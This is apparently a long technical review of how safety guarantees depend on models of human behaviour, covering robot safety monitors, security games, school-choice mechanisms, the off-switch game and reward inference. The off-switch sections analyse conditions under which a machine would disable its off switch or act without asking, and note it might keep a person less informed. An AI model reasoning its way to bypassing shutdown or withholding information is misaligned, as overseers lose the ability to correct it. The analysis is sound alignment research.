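The distracted driver ignored the robot from the start, which gave the monitor time to detect this. A driver who spends several seconds making room for the robot and then looks down at a phone is more dangerous, because by then the monitor has good evidence that the driver is cooperating.

The delivery robot in the corridor shows why detecting the change may not be enough. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, and a worst-case monitor would start braking 2.75 metres from a person who can walk at 2 metres per second. Suppose the person has stepped aside and waited, so the monitor rules out any movement towards the robot and allows only for the robot's own stopping distance, 0.75 metres. When the gap is 1 metre, the person steps forward. Even if the monitor detects this instantly and brakes as hard as it can, the robot touches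 the person 0.3 seconds later, still moving at about 1 metre per second.

The worst-case guarantee covers only states outside the worst-case tube, so switching back to that tube does not restore the guarantee for a robot that was already deep inside it when the person moved. While a monitor relies on its model of a person, the guarantee therefore requires that the person not deviate from the model faster than the robot can get back to a safe distance.

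Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, also warns that wrong or late inference can lead to catastrophic failure in safety filters that learn about a person as they go. In Hu's simulation, a car must infer whether someone crossing the road is on foot, moving at up to 2 metres per second along one axis, or on a Segway at up to 8. The filter ignores either possibility once its probability falls below 0.2, so it can stop protecting against a Segway rider it still considers almost 20% likely. A simulated opponent learned to delay the identification by moving in a way that kept the car's belief close to even. That should mainly make the car cautious, since it guards against both possibilities while both stay above 0.2, but confident belief in the wrong one would be worse because the car would stop guarding against the other.

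Hu's method allows for errors in the inference. It identifies situations in which the inference should be reliable, and runs many simulated encounters to bound the filter's failure rate in those situations. This bound applies to people only if they behave like the simulated opponents.

### Guarantees that depend on how ties are broken

Security planners also use Stackelberg games, and researchers have tested the assumption of rationality in these games on hundreds of people. The defender commits to a randomized patrol schedule, and the attacker then studies it and picks a target. The ARMOR program began scheduling security this way at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a similar system in October 2009. Given the payoffs, these systems' algorithms compute the best schedule and the defender's expected payoff. This payoff is guaranteed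 only if the attacker chooses the best target available.

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses a small game to show how much can depend on this condition. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

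If the leader commits to b, a rational follower plays d and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between a and b, the follower still prefers d, and the leader averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play b a third of the time, which gives the follower the same average payoff from c and d. If the follower picks d, the leader averages 3.67. Standard algorithms assume that followers break such ties in the leader's favour. But the follower would do just as well by choosing c, and the leader would then average only 1.67.

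The usual defence of the assumption is that the leader can break the tie with a tiny adjustment. Playing b 34% of the time makes d better for the follower by 0.02 points, which is enough for a perfectly rational follower, but a noisily rational one with β = 5 would still choose c 47% of the time. The coin toss is safer because it makes d better by half a point, so the same follower chooses d 92% of the time and the leader averages 3.35. At the exact tie, a noisily rational follower splits evenly between c and d whatever β is, and the leader averages 2.67.

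Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Beyond Best Response*. When a commitment leaves the follower with tied options, the leader's payoff approaches the average over those options as β grows, whereas the standard calculation assumes the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. The optimal commitment often creates ties, as it does here, because the algorithm pushes the follower to the point of indifference. In one simulated computer network protected by decoys, the defence had a value of −63.1 under the standard analysis but earned only about −80 against noisily rational attackers.

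Rahman and colleagues computed a defence for noisily rational attackers, and it did better than the standard one in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed β and true β. They also tried attackers who followed other decision rules. In one network, the new defence won against 12 of 18 attackers and lost narrowly to four, all of whom concentrated on a single best target. Because no people took part, these mathematical results don't show which mistakes people make.

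It is safe to assume a rational opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. A perfectly rational opponent is then the worst possible one, and any mistake helps the defender. The collision-avoidance game behind the backward reachable tube can therefore use a perfect opponent. But security games are usually not zero-sum. An attacker may care about publicity while the defender cares about lives, so a target that is slightly worse for the attacker can be far worse for the defender.

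### People playing the attacker

Pita, Jain and colleagues turned the airport problem into a treasure game. Three pirates guard eight doors, matching the airport's eight terminals, and the player opens one door. Each door has a reward for the player if it is unguarded and a penalty if it is guarded, and the pirates have payoffs of their own. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students each started with 8 dollars and won or lost 15 cents per point. Depending on the condition, players knew nothing about the guards' schedule, saw 5 or 20 rounds of it, or saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. Forty students faced each defence in each condition.

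In one set of payoffs, the perfect-rationality defence should have earned the pirates an average of +0.39, but it earned −2.19 when players saw the exact probabilities. Only 5 of the 40 players opened the door that the algorithm had predicted. The pirates would have done better with a worst-case defence, which assumes nothing about which door the player will open and would have earned at least −1.63.

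Their alternative, COBRA, relaxes the assumption in two ways. It allows for the player choosing any door within 2.5 points of the best one, and prepares for whichever of these is worst for the pirates. It also allows for players who have seen little of the schedule and so imagine that the guards are spread more evenly than they are. If x is the true probability of a guard at a door, COBRA assumes that the player perceives a mixture of x and an even spread, with weight α on the even spread. In the same game, a version with α = 0.37 earned −0.33. Its success surprised Pita and colleagues, who had expected α = 0 to work best for players who saw the exact probabilities.

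The researchers designed three of their four sets of payoffs so that small deviations by the player would hurt the pirates, so the results show how badly the standard defence can fail, not how badly it usually does. In one of these three sets, the standard defence beat every alternative when players had full information. COBRA did better, scoring −1.35 against −1.50, only after the researchers tried another value of α on 40 new players. The fourth set was zero-sum, where the standard and worst-case defences were identical.

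COBRA also has a sharp cutoff, giving little protection to any target outside its 2.5-point band. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) found a case where one target offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA guarded it at most 5% of the time. About one player in ten attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points for each attack made while the target was unguarded.

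Yang and colleagues instead computed defences against a noisily rational attacker, using a model that economists call quantal response. In this model, even the least attractive target has some chance of being attacked. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and at least 80 people played each game. They tested seven sets of payoffs, with β set at 0.55 or 0.76 from earlier data. Their defences did significantly better than the worst-case defence in all seven, the perfect-rationality defence in six and COBRA in five.

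### Limiting the loss from a mistake

A quantal-response defence depends on β and on the formula itself. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that needs neither. It still starts from the attacker's best target, but it adds a condition for every other target:

defender's loss ≤ k × attacker's loss.

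MATCH limits the defender's loss to k times the attacker's, with both losses measured against what each side would get if the attacker chose its best target. With k = 1, an attacker whose choice lowers its own expected value by half a point can lower the defender's by at most half a point. With k = 0, the defender gets the worst-case guarantee, and as k grows, MATCH approaches the defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

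In the small game above, the leader always loses 2 points when the follower plays c instead of d. With k = 4, the condition requires the follower to lose at least half a point by playing c, so the leader uses the coin toss and can promise 3.5. With k = 1, the follower must lose 2 points, so the leader has to play b every time and can promise only 3, in exchange for protection against mistakes that lose the follower little.

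MATCH requires knowing how much people lose by each mistake, but not how often they make mistakes. If the defender has misjudged how much the attacker values a target, an apparently serious mistake may be the attacker's best choice, and the bound no longer holds. An attacker willing to lose a great deal can also still do great harm.

In the experiments, 363 people recruited online played 8,823 games for a base payment of $1.50 and a bonus that depended on their results. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH with k = 1 earned significantly more than the quantal-response defence in 42, significantly less in 6, and about the same in 52. The quantal-response model's predictions also failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100. The researchers then re-estimated β separately for 15 of the games that MATCH had won, and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, MATCH still won 8 of the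 games and drew 7. A better β therefore does not always prevent the quantal-response defence from losing, but the researchers retested only games it had already lost, so the results do not show how often it would.

A year later the result reversed. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the exponential formula but changed what the attacker values. Instead of expected value, which multiplies each payoff by its probability, their attacker simply adds up three things:

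−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 players. The penalty is a negative number, so a larger penalty makes the target less attractive. The model values a gamble in a strange way, since the penalty counts just as much when a guard is unlikely to be there. But it described people better, fitting the choices in 51% of 100 games, compared with 8% for the original model. In 22 new games, the defence based on the new model beat MATCH 13 times and lost once. Against a version of MATCH that used the new values and a tuned k, it won only 5 times and lost 3 times.

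Nguyen and colleagues also recruited members and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, with 27 playing each game. These experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated β of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. The new defence earned more than the perfect-rationality defence in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. Its advantage over MATCH shrank to 6 wins and 3 losses, with 13 draws. When the game grew from 8 targets to 24, this advantage was again smaller, at 8 wins and 3 losses, but it rose to 11 wins and 1 loss after the researchers re-estimated the weights from new data.

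These experiments are good evidence against assuming perfect rationality, but they do not settle what to assume instead. The best model earned the most on average, but it failed to fit about half of the games used to test its predictions, and its weights changed with the players and the size of the game. MATCH usually earned less, but it provided a bound that did not depend on those weights. A defender who will face thousands of small thefts might reasonably prefer the better average. For a rare attack that could kill many people, the bound seems more valuable, because the defender will never have enough data on real attackers to check a model. None of the players was a real attacker, and none risked more than a few dollars.

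People's choices may also depend on what happened to them in the previous round. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a small computer network against an automated attacker for 40 rounds. The players were more likely to protect the same point again after a successful defence than after a failure, a habit that the automated defenders lacked. A noisily rational model with fixed values and a fixed β does not account for this habit. Half of the players also saw forecasts based on the attacker's strategy, but the forecasts did not reliably improve their results. With 40 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

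### When telling the truth is the best strategy

The people in these games had to weigh risks, which is hard. Economists have also designed systems in which the best choice is simple. A strategy-proof mechanism is a set of rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever anyone else does, so a rational person has no reason to lie.

Many cities assign school places with a mechanism of this kind, called deferred acceptance. Each family ranks the schools, and each child applies to the first one on the list. Schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority, up to their capacity, and reject the rest. A rejected child applies to the next school on the list, which compares the child with the applicants it has kept and may drop one of them to make room. The places become final when there are no more rejections. Listing a popular school first therefore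 doesn't reduce a child's chances at the other schools.

The mechanism's two guarantees depend on people in different ways. The first is that no family can gain by lying, however the other families behave. The second rules out what economists call justified envy, where a child prefers a school that gave a place to someone with lower priority. This second guarantee holds for the rankings that families submit, so it holds for their real preferences only if they tell the truth.

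In a recent laboratory test of deferred acceptance, most people did not report their preferences truthfully, even though the mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that they could not gain by lying. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents and 216 students competed in groups of 18 for 18 places at seven imaginary schools, with £55 for anyone who got their top choice. Only 26% of parents and 22% of students ranked the schools truthfully under deferred acceptance. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation, because 88% of the participants passed a quiz on them. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were less truthful. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that strategy-proofness does not mean that people "recognize, trust, or follow" the truthful strategy.

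Freer and colleagues list earlier studies of deferred acceptance with truth-telling rates from 16% to above 90%, depending on the design. A designer therefore cannot assume that the misreporting rate from one experiment will hold elsewhere.

Yet the false rankings did surprisingly little damage under deferred acceptance. Most of them did not change which school the person got, and none led to a better one. Justified envy was fairly rare. It was about twice as common, affecting 29% of students, under a rival mechanism designed to give families schools they like better. Parents manipulated that mechanism at about the same rate, but more of their manipulations affected the outcome. The simple bound P(harm) ≤ δ + η would be useless here, since about three quarters of parents departed from the model. Deferred acceptance still worked fairly well because its results were not very sensitive to the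 mistakes people actually made.

Another approach is to make the truthful strategy easier to recognise. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter standard, under which a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a person might first depart from the truth, the worst outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. People can then see that honesty is best without working out what everyone else might do.

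Honest bidding can be the best strategy in two auctions but easier to recognise as best in one of them. Suppose a painting is worth £50 to a bidder. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid £50. But a truthful bidder may end up with nothing, while someone who bids £40 may win the painting for £10, so the advantage of honesty is not obvious. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, a bidder who leaves at £30 gains nothing, and one who stays in, planning to leave at £50, can't do worse. In Li's laboratory experiments, people kept closer to the truthful strategy in rising-price auctions than in sealed ones.

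Deferred acceptance does not always meet the stricter standard, because a family that ranks schools truthfully may end up with its third choice, while one that lists its second choice first may get that school. But truthful ranking is obviously best when a child's priority guarantees a place at the family's favourite school if the family ranks it first. Freer and colleagues found that parents rarely made a mistake in this situation, although students made one significantly more often.

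## Will a machine that learns from people still defer to them when they err?

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine has to learn its goal from people, just as a school-choice mechanism relies on families to report their preferences because nobody else knows them. The hope is that such a machine will also let people switch it off, because a person's attempt to do so is evidence that something is wrong.

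### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a theorem. Their game has a human, a machine and one possible action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims for whatever is best for the human. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. This yields U.
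- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The machine's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The machine leaves the switch alone if Δ is positive.

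A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or zero. So Δ is never negative, and an uncertain machine never gains by bypassing a rational human. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better.

As a corollary, if the machine is certain of U, the value of the action, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. For example, if the machine is sure the action is worth 10, waiting for someone who allows such actions 99% of the time is worth 9.9, so the machine does better by acting at once.

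### How much human error the machine will tolerate

Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and a human who makes the wrong decision at rate e. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the machine waits, the human allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

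Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 7, only if e, the chance that the human errs, is below about 18%. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so e must be below about 2% for waiting to be worth more.

The threshold is the point at which pressing the switch no longer changes the machine's decision. If the machine is 90% sure the action is good and e is 5%, a press raises the probability that the action is bad from 10% to 68%, and the expected value of acting drops to about −10. If e is 25%, a press raises that probability only to 25%, and acting still has an expected value of +2.5. Since the machine would still favor acting after the human tried to stop it, it bypasses the switch beforehand. Under the theorem, people therefore have no authority over the machine beyond the evidence their choices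 provide.

Whether the machine defers depends on its estimate of e rather than the true rate. If people err 5% of the time but the machine estimates 25%, it bypasses them and gets 7 instead of 8.45. If they err 40% of the time but the machine estimates 5%, it waits, although waiting is actually worth only 4.6. A designer could ensure deference by fixing the estimate at zero, but the machine would then treat every mistaken choice as a true sign of what the person wants.

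Maximising expected value is also different from minimising harm. If e, the human's error rate, is 20%, the machine acts at once and the bad outcome happens 10% of the time, compared with 2% if it had waited. Waiting has a lower expected value because the human would also have stopped a fifth of the good actions.

Deference can fade as the machine learns. Suppose the human errs one time in twelve. A machine that is 90% sure of a decision asks for permission, and when the human gives it, the machine's confidence rises to 99%. If the same decision comes up again, the human's 8% error rate is above the 2% threshold, so the machine no longer asks. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only new information about U. They acknowledge that if there were another source, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

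### Careful and careless supervisors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a noisily rational human. Because switching off is worth 0, the usual formula reduces to

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U)).

The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a perfectly rational human has a β of zero in the paper. In the example above, the machine waits if it believes β is higher than about 0.13. At that value, the human wrongly stops the good action about 21% of the time and allows the bad one about 6% of the time.

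If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × β × E[π(U) × (1 − π(U))] − |μ| × P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what waiting would cost if the human overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might. The first term is the value of the connection between the human's decision and U. At β = 0 there is no connection, and waiting costs half of |μ|.

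A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But the car would treat an adult the same way if it wrongly rated the adult's judgement as no better than a toddler's. Making the machine more uncertain about its goal would strengthen its incentive to defer, but in their simulations it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

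In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the normal distribution and the noisily rational formula, which they considered unrealistic. They modeled a human who errs as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite. For any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case.

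Separating the human's two error rates changes the result considerably. In the example, let x be the rate at which the human stops good actions and y the rate at which they let bad ones through. The machine waits if 9x + 2y is less than 2. It would therefore wait for a careless supervisor who never stops a good action and catches only one bad action in ten, but bypass a cautious supervisor who catches every bad action and also stops a quarter of the good ones.

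In this example, asking even a perfect supervisor earns the machine only 2 points more than acting at once, so it would also bypass the supervisor if the penalty for asking were more than 2 points. The original theorem assumes that asking has no penalty and that the human decides in time, which supervisors of automated systems often fail to do.

### A rational human who knows less than the machine

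In these versions of the game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

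| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and so refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, the best they can achieve.

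Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person observes everything the assistant observes, and that it never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, although the two results suggest the opposite.

In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new types of code, suppose the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The assistant then does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, which gives an average of 4/3. Always asking would give only 7/6. By asking about only one type, the assistant lets the person know which type of code a question is about, and the person can now make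 good use of that information.

Explanations can backfire in a similar way. An assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting for the person's decision. But when it can send only a limited number of different messages, in some games one extra message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. In some games, a person who infers nothing from the assistant's questions also does worse with more information, so the assistant would have a reason to keep that person less informed.

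In the file-deletion games, the person gains on average when the assistant asks less often. This loss of deference is worrying only if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about or the assistant's beliefs are wrong. Garber and colleagues point out that payoff functions often cannot express everything people want. Their paper does not settle how often situations like its examples arise in practice.

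### Learning a goal with the wrong human model

The off-switch game starts from the machine's beliefs about U. A real machine would have to form those beliefs by watching people, a task known as reward inference. The usual method is to assume a human model, often the noisily rational one, and find the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose a person with β = 1 picks the better of two options 73% of the time, so the options differ in value by 1. A machine that wrongly assumes β = 5 will infer a difference of 0.2. It still ranks the options correctly, but it would give up the better one to avoid a penalty of 0.5.

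Systematic mistakes can mislead the machine much more. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including shortsightedness, excessive optimism and aversion to losses. It used simulations because nobody can be sure of a real person's reward function. When the machine assumed that these people were noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one case, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The machine concludes that the small reward is worth almost as much as the large one.

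A roughly correct model often avoided this. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong form of shortsightedness also worked better than assuming none.

If a machine models a person accurately, the person's irrationality can even reveal more about their goals than rational behaviour would. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing this driver typically raised the machine's probability for the true preference from 25% to 50%.

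### How much a small error in the model matters

Since no model of people will be exact, reward inference is useful for safety only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that this can fail and give conditions under which it holds. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the actions people take, of the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it. It is zero for a perfect model, and about 0.01 for a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads when the real chance is 57%.

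The failure involves actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of recorded actions, the machine infers a goal. But people with a very different goal could behave as the model says, except that they strongly favour narrow ranges of actions around the recorded ones. These ranges can be so narrow that the KL divergence between people's behaviour and the model is arbitrarily small. The machine has seen only the recorded actions, so it infers the wrong goal, and the error can be at least half the width of the range of possible goals.

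Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data exactly. People with that bias would also rarely produce those data, since most of their actions would fall outside the favoured ranges.

The positive result describes the goal by a set of numbers θ, such as the reward for reaching a certain place. It has two conditions:

- Exactly one value of θ fits the data best under the true human model.
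- For every action, the logarithm of its probability forms a single hill when plotted against θ, with a downward curvature of at least c everywhere. This has to hold both for the assumed model and for real behaviour.

Then, averaged over the data that people might produce,

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is measured at the true θ, in the situations that people actually reach.

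The reason is easiest to see when data are plentiful. Each θ has a score, the average log-probability that the assumed model assigns to what people did. These scores form a hill with curvature of at least c, and the machine picks the top. A point at distance d from the top is at least c × d²/2 lower. The true θ scores below a perfect model by exactly the KL divergence, and no θ can score above a perfect model, so the true θ is at most the KL divergence below the top. For the true θ, c × d²/2 is therefore at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

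With c = 2, a divergence of 0.04 limits the error in θ to 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits it to 0.1. The bound on the squared error grows linearly with the divergence, so halving the error bound requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The second condition can fail even in a small problem, though it sounds mild. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. On a grid of nine squares, however, Hong and colleagues found a case where moving up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The plot then has two peaks, and a small error in the model could move the highest point from one to the other.

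In their experiments, small errors in the model never led to large errors in the goal. Some simulated people crossed a grid while underestimating how often they would slip or undervaluing later rewards. Others steered a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander with mistaken ideas about its engines.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, then tried a series of human models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the machine inferred the landing pad's position. This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had placed the pad.

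The theory is better at explaining this trend than at guaranteeing any particular accuracy. For shortsighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence using the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. In a setting like their grid experiments, if the model assumes a factor of 0.98 and the person's real factor is 0.95, the formula allows a divergence of up to 900. The inferred reward in those experiments could not be wrong by more than 3, so the bound is not useful unless c is very large.

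Outside a laboratory, nobody knows c, and measuring the divergence requires knowing the person's true goal. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could infer a catastrophically wrong goal without realising it. A small error in θ does not guarantee limited harm either, because in some environments slightly different goals lead to very different outcomes.

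### Options that the person never had

Reward inference also requires knowing which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A machine that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, even though the purchase is no evidence of which packet they would prefer.

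If a person chooses something that is not on the machine's list of their options, the machine can detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour. It can't detect other errors in the list this way. Freedman and colleagues simulated them on grids with patches of lava, and measured the value lost compared with a machine that had the right list. When the best route was on both the person's and the machine's lists, the average loss was close to zero. When the best route was only on the machine's list, which also contained all of the person's options, the average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the person also had options that the machine had left out.

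A machine can infer the opposite of a person's goal when its list of the person's options includes some they didn't have and omits one they did. Suppose a person can choose only between two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the machine's list is shorter and has less lava, the machine concludes that the person wants a long walk through as much lava as possible. Most errors in the list were harmless. Even for this type of error the median loss was zero, so a few very large losses account for the high average.

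Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a longer list. A longer list makes the worst case less likely, but it can still go wrong. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The machine's list contained all of these routes plus one that avoided the lava altogether but did not end at the goal, and the loss was 0.67.

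### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

However long a machine watches people, it cannot learn both their goals and their mistakes without assuming a human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Observation reveals at most the person's policy, p(R), which is what they do in each situation. Any R is compatible with that policy, because there is always a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

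Suppose someone eats chocolate every evening. They may like chocolate and be good at getting what they like. They may hate it and consistently do the opposite of what they want. Or they may want nothing and eat it out of habit. All three explanations predict that they will eat chocolate tomorrow, so watching them for more evenings will not show which is right. A machine that tries to serve this person takes a serious risk, because for any policy it adopts, there is some possible reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

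Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, a planner that ignores rewards is hardly more complex than the behaviour itself. The same is true of a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. And if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe a person with the opposite goal who pursues it backwards.

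The proof that any reward fits is simple and secure, but the argument about simplicity is open to challenge. It requires the sensible explanation of human behaviour to be longer than the strange ones. But the strange ones are built from a description of the behaviour, and the shortest such description might be the sensible explanation itself, which would make the sensible explanation slightly shorter. The same reasoning might also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, since a "law" that merely lists everything that happens fits all the data in physics, yet few physicists draw that conclusion. The challenge has less force against the reversed pair, because a program that minimises something is as short as one that maximises it.

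The comparison with physics also fails in an important respect. Physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, but a machine may act differently depending on which of two goals it adopts, even if both predict the same human behaviour. If the goals are R and −R, it would do opposite things under each.

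Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing behaviour cannot settle what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, so designers must add normative assumptions that do. A follow-up, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such assumptions can narrow the possibilities to a reasonable reward function. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, a designer might assume that people are sincere when they say they regret a choice. That is plausible, but talking is also behaviour, so the machine cannot check the assumption by listening to people say more.

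A machine can have a human model that predicts people perfectly and still infer the wrong goal. The bound from Hong and colleagues does not solve this, because it requires the model to be nearly right about how people with the true goal behave.

The same ambiguity affects the off switch. Suppose a person allows a certain action 95% of the time. Either the action is good and the person errs 5% of the time, or it is bad and the person errs 95% of the time. The machine cannot infer which is true from the person's decisions alone, so it has to start by assuming that people are right more often than they are wrong. That assumption is safe when people judge whether a robot is about to run into someone, but less safe when they evaluate work they cannot easily check, as human judges do in debates between AI systems.

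## Can data about people replace assumptions about them?

A designer can record how people behave, fit a model to the recordings, and use the model's probabilities in a safety proof instead of assumptions. No fitted model is exactly right, so the guarantee needs an allowance for the model's error. Over a long encounter, that allowance can be far larger than the risk in the original proof.

### How a small error adds up

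One common measure of the error is total variation, the largest difference between an event's real probability and the model's probability for it. Suppose a model gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping into the road in the next tenth of a second and a 99% chance of waiting. If the real chance of stepping out is 1.01%, the total variation is 0.0001.

Now suppose that the error is at most ε at each of T steps, and that the system would cause harm with probability at most δ if people followed the model exactly. With real people,

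P(harm) ≤ δ + Tε.

The proof, most of which appears in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), compares two encounters. In one the person acts as real people do, and in the other as the model predicts. The proof links their random choices so that they pick the same action as often as possible. While the encounters remain identical, they diverge at the next step with probability at most ε, so the chance that they diverge within T steps is at most Tε. If they never diverge, harm happens in both or in neither, as *REBA* (2026) notes for any process that might reach a given set of states. The real risk can therefore exceed the modelled risk by at most Tε. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) relies on a similar result for a system that learns its own model.

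Suppose δ is one in a million, ε is 0.0001 and T is 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten steps a second. The bound is then about one in ten, almost all of it from the model's error. To reduce the bound to two in a million, the designer would need an ε of one in a billion.

The bound can be close to the real risk. If the model leaves out a one-in-10,000 chance per step that the person walks in front of the car, and this always ends in a collision, the real risk is about 9.5%. If the model is wrong only about which hand the person waves, the bound is the same but the risk does not change.

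The model's error also has to be small in the situations that the system's own behaviour creates. A model that accurately predicts how pedestrians react to a slow car may be badly wrong about how they react to a fast one.

### Rare behaviour on German motorways

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested how well such models describe rare behaviour. The lowest allowed probability of a violation (δ) they could find in earlier work on robots and cars was 0.001. If that applies to each ten seconds of driving, the guarantee allows an average of one violation every three hours or slightly less. They estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers have a violation in fewer than one in ten million ten-second periods, and they argue that automated systems need a rate of about one in 100 million.

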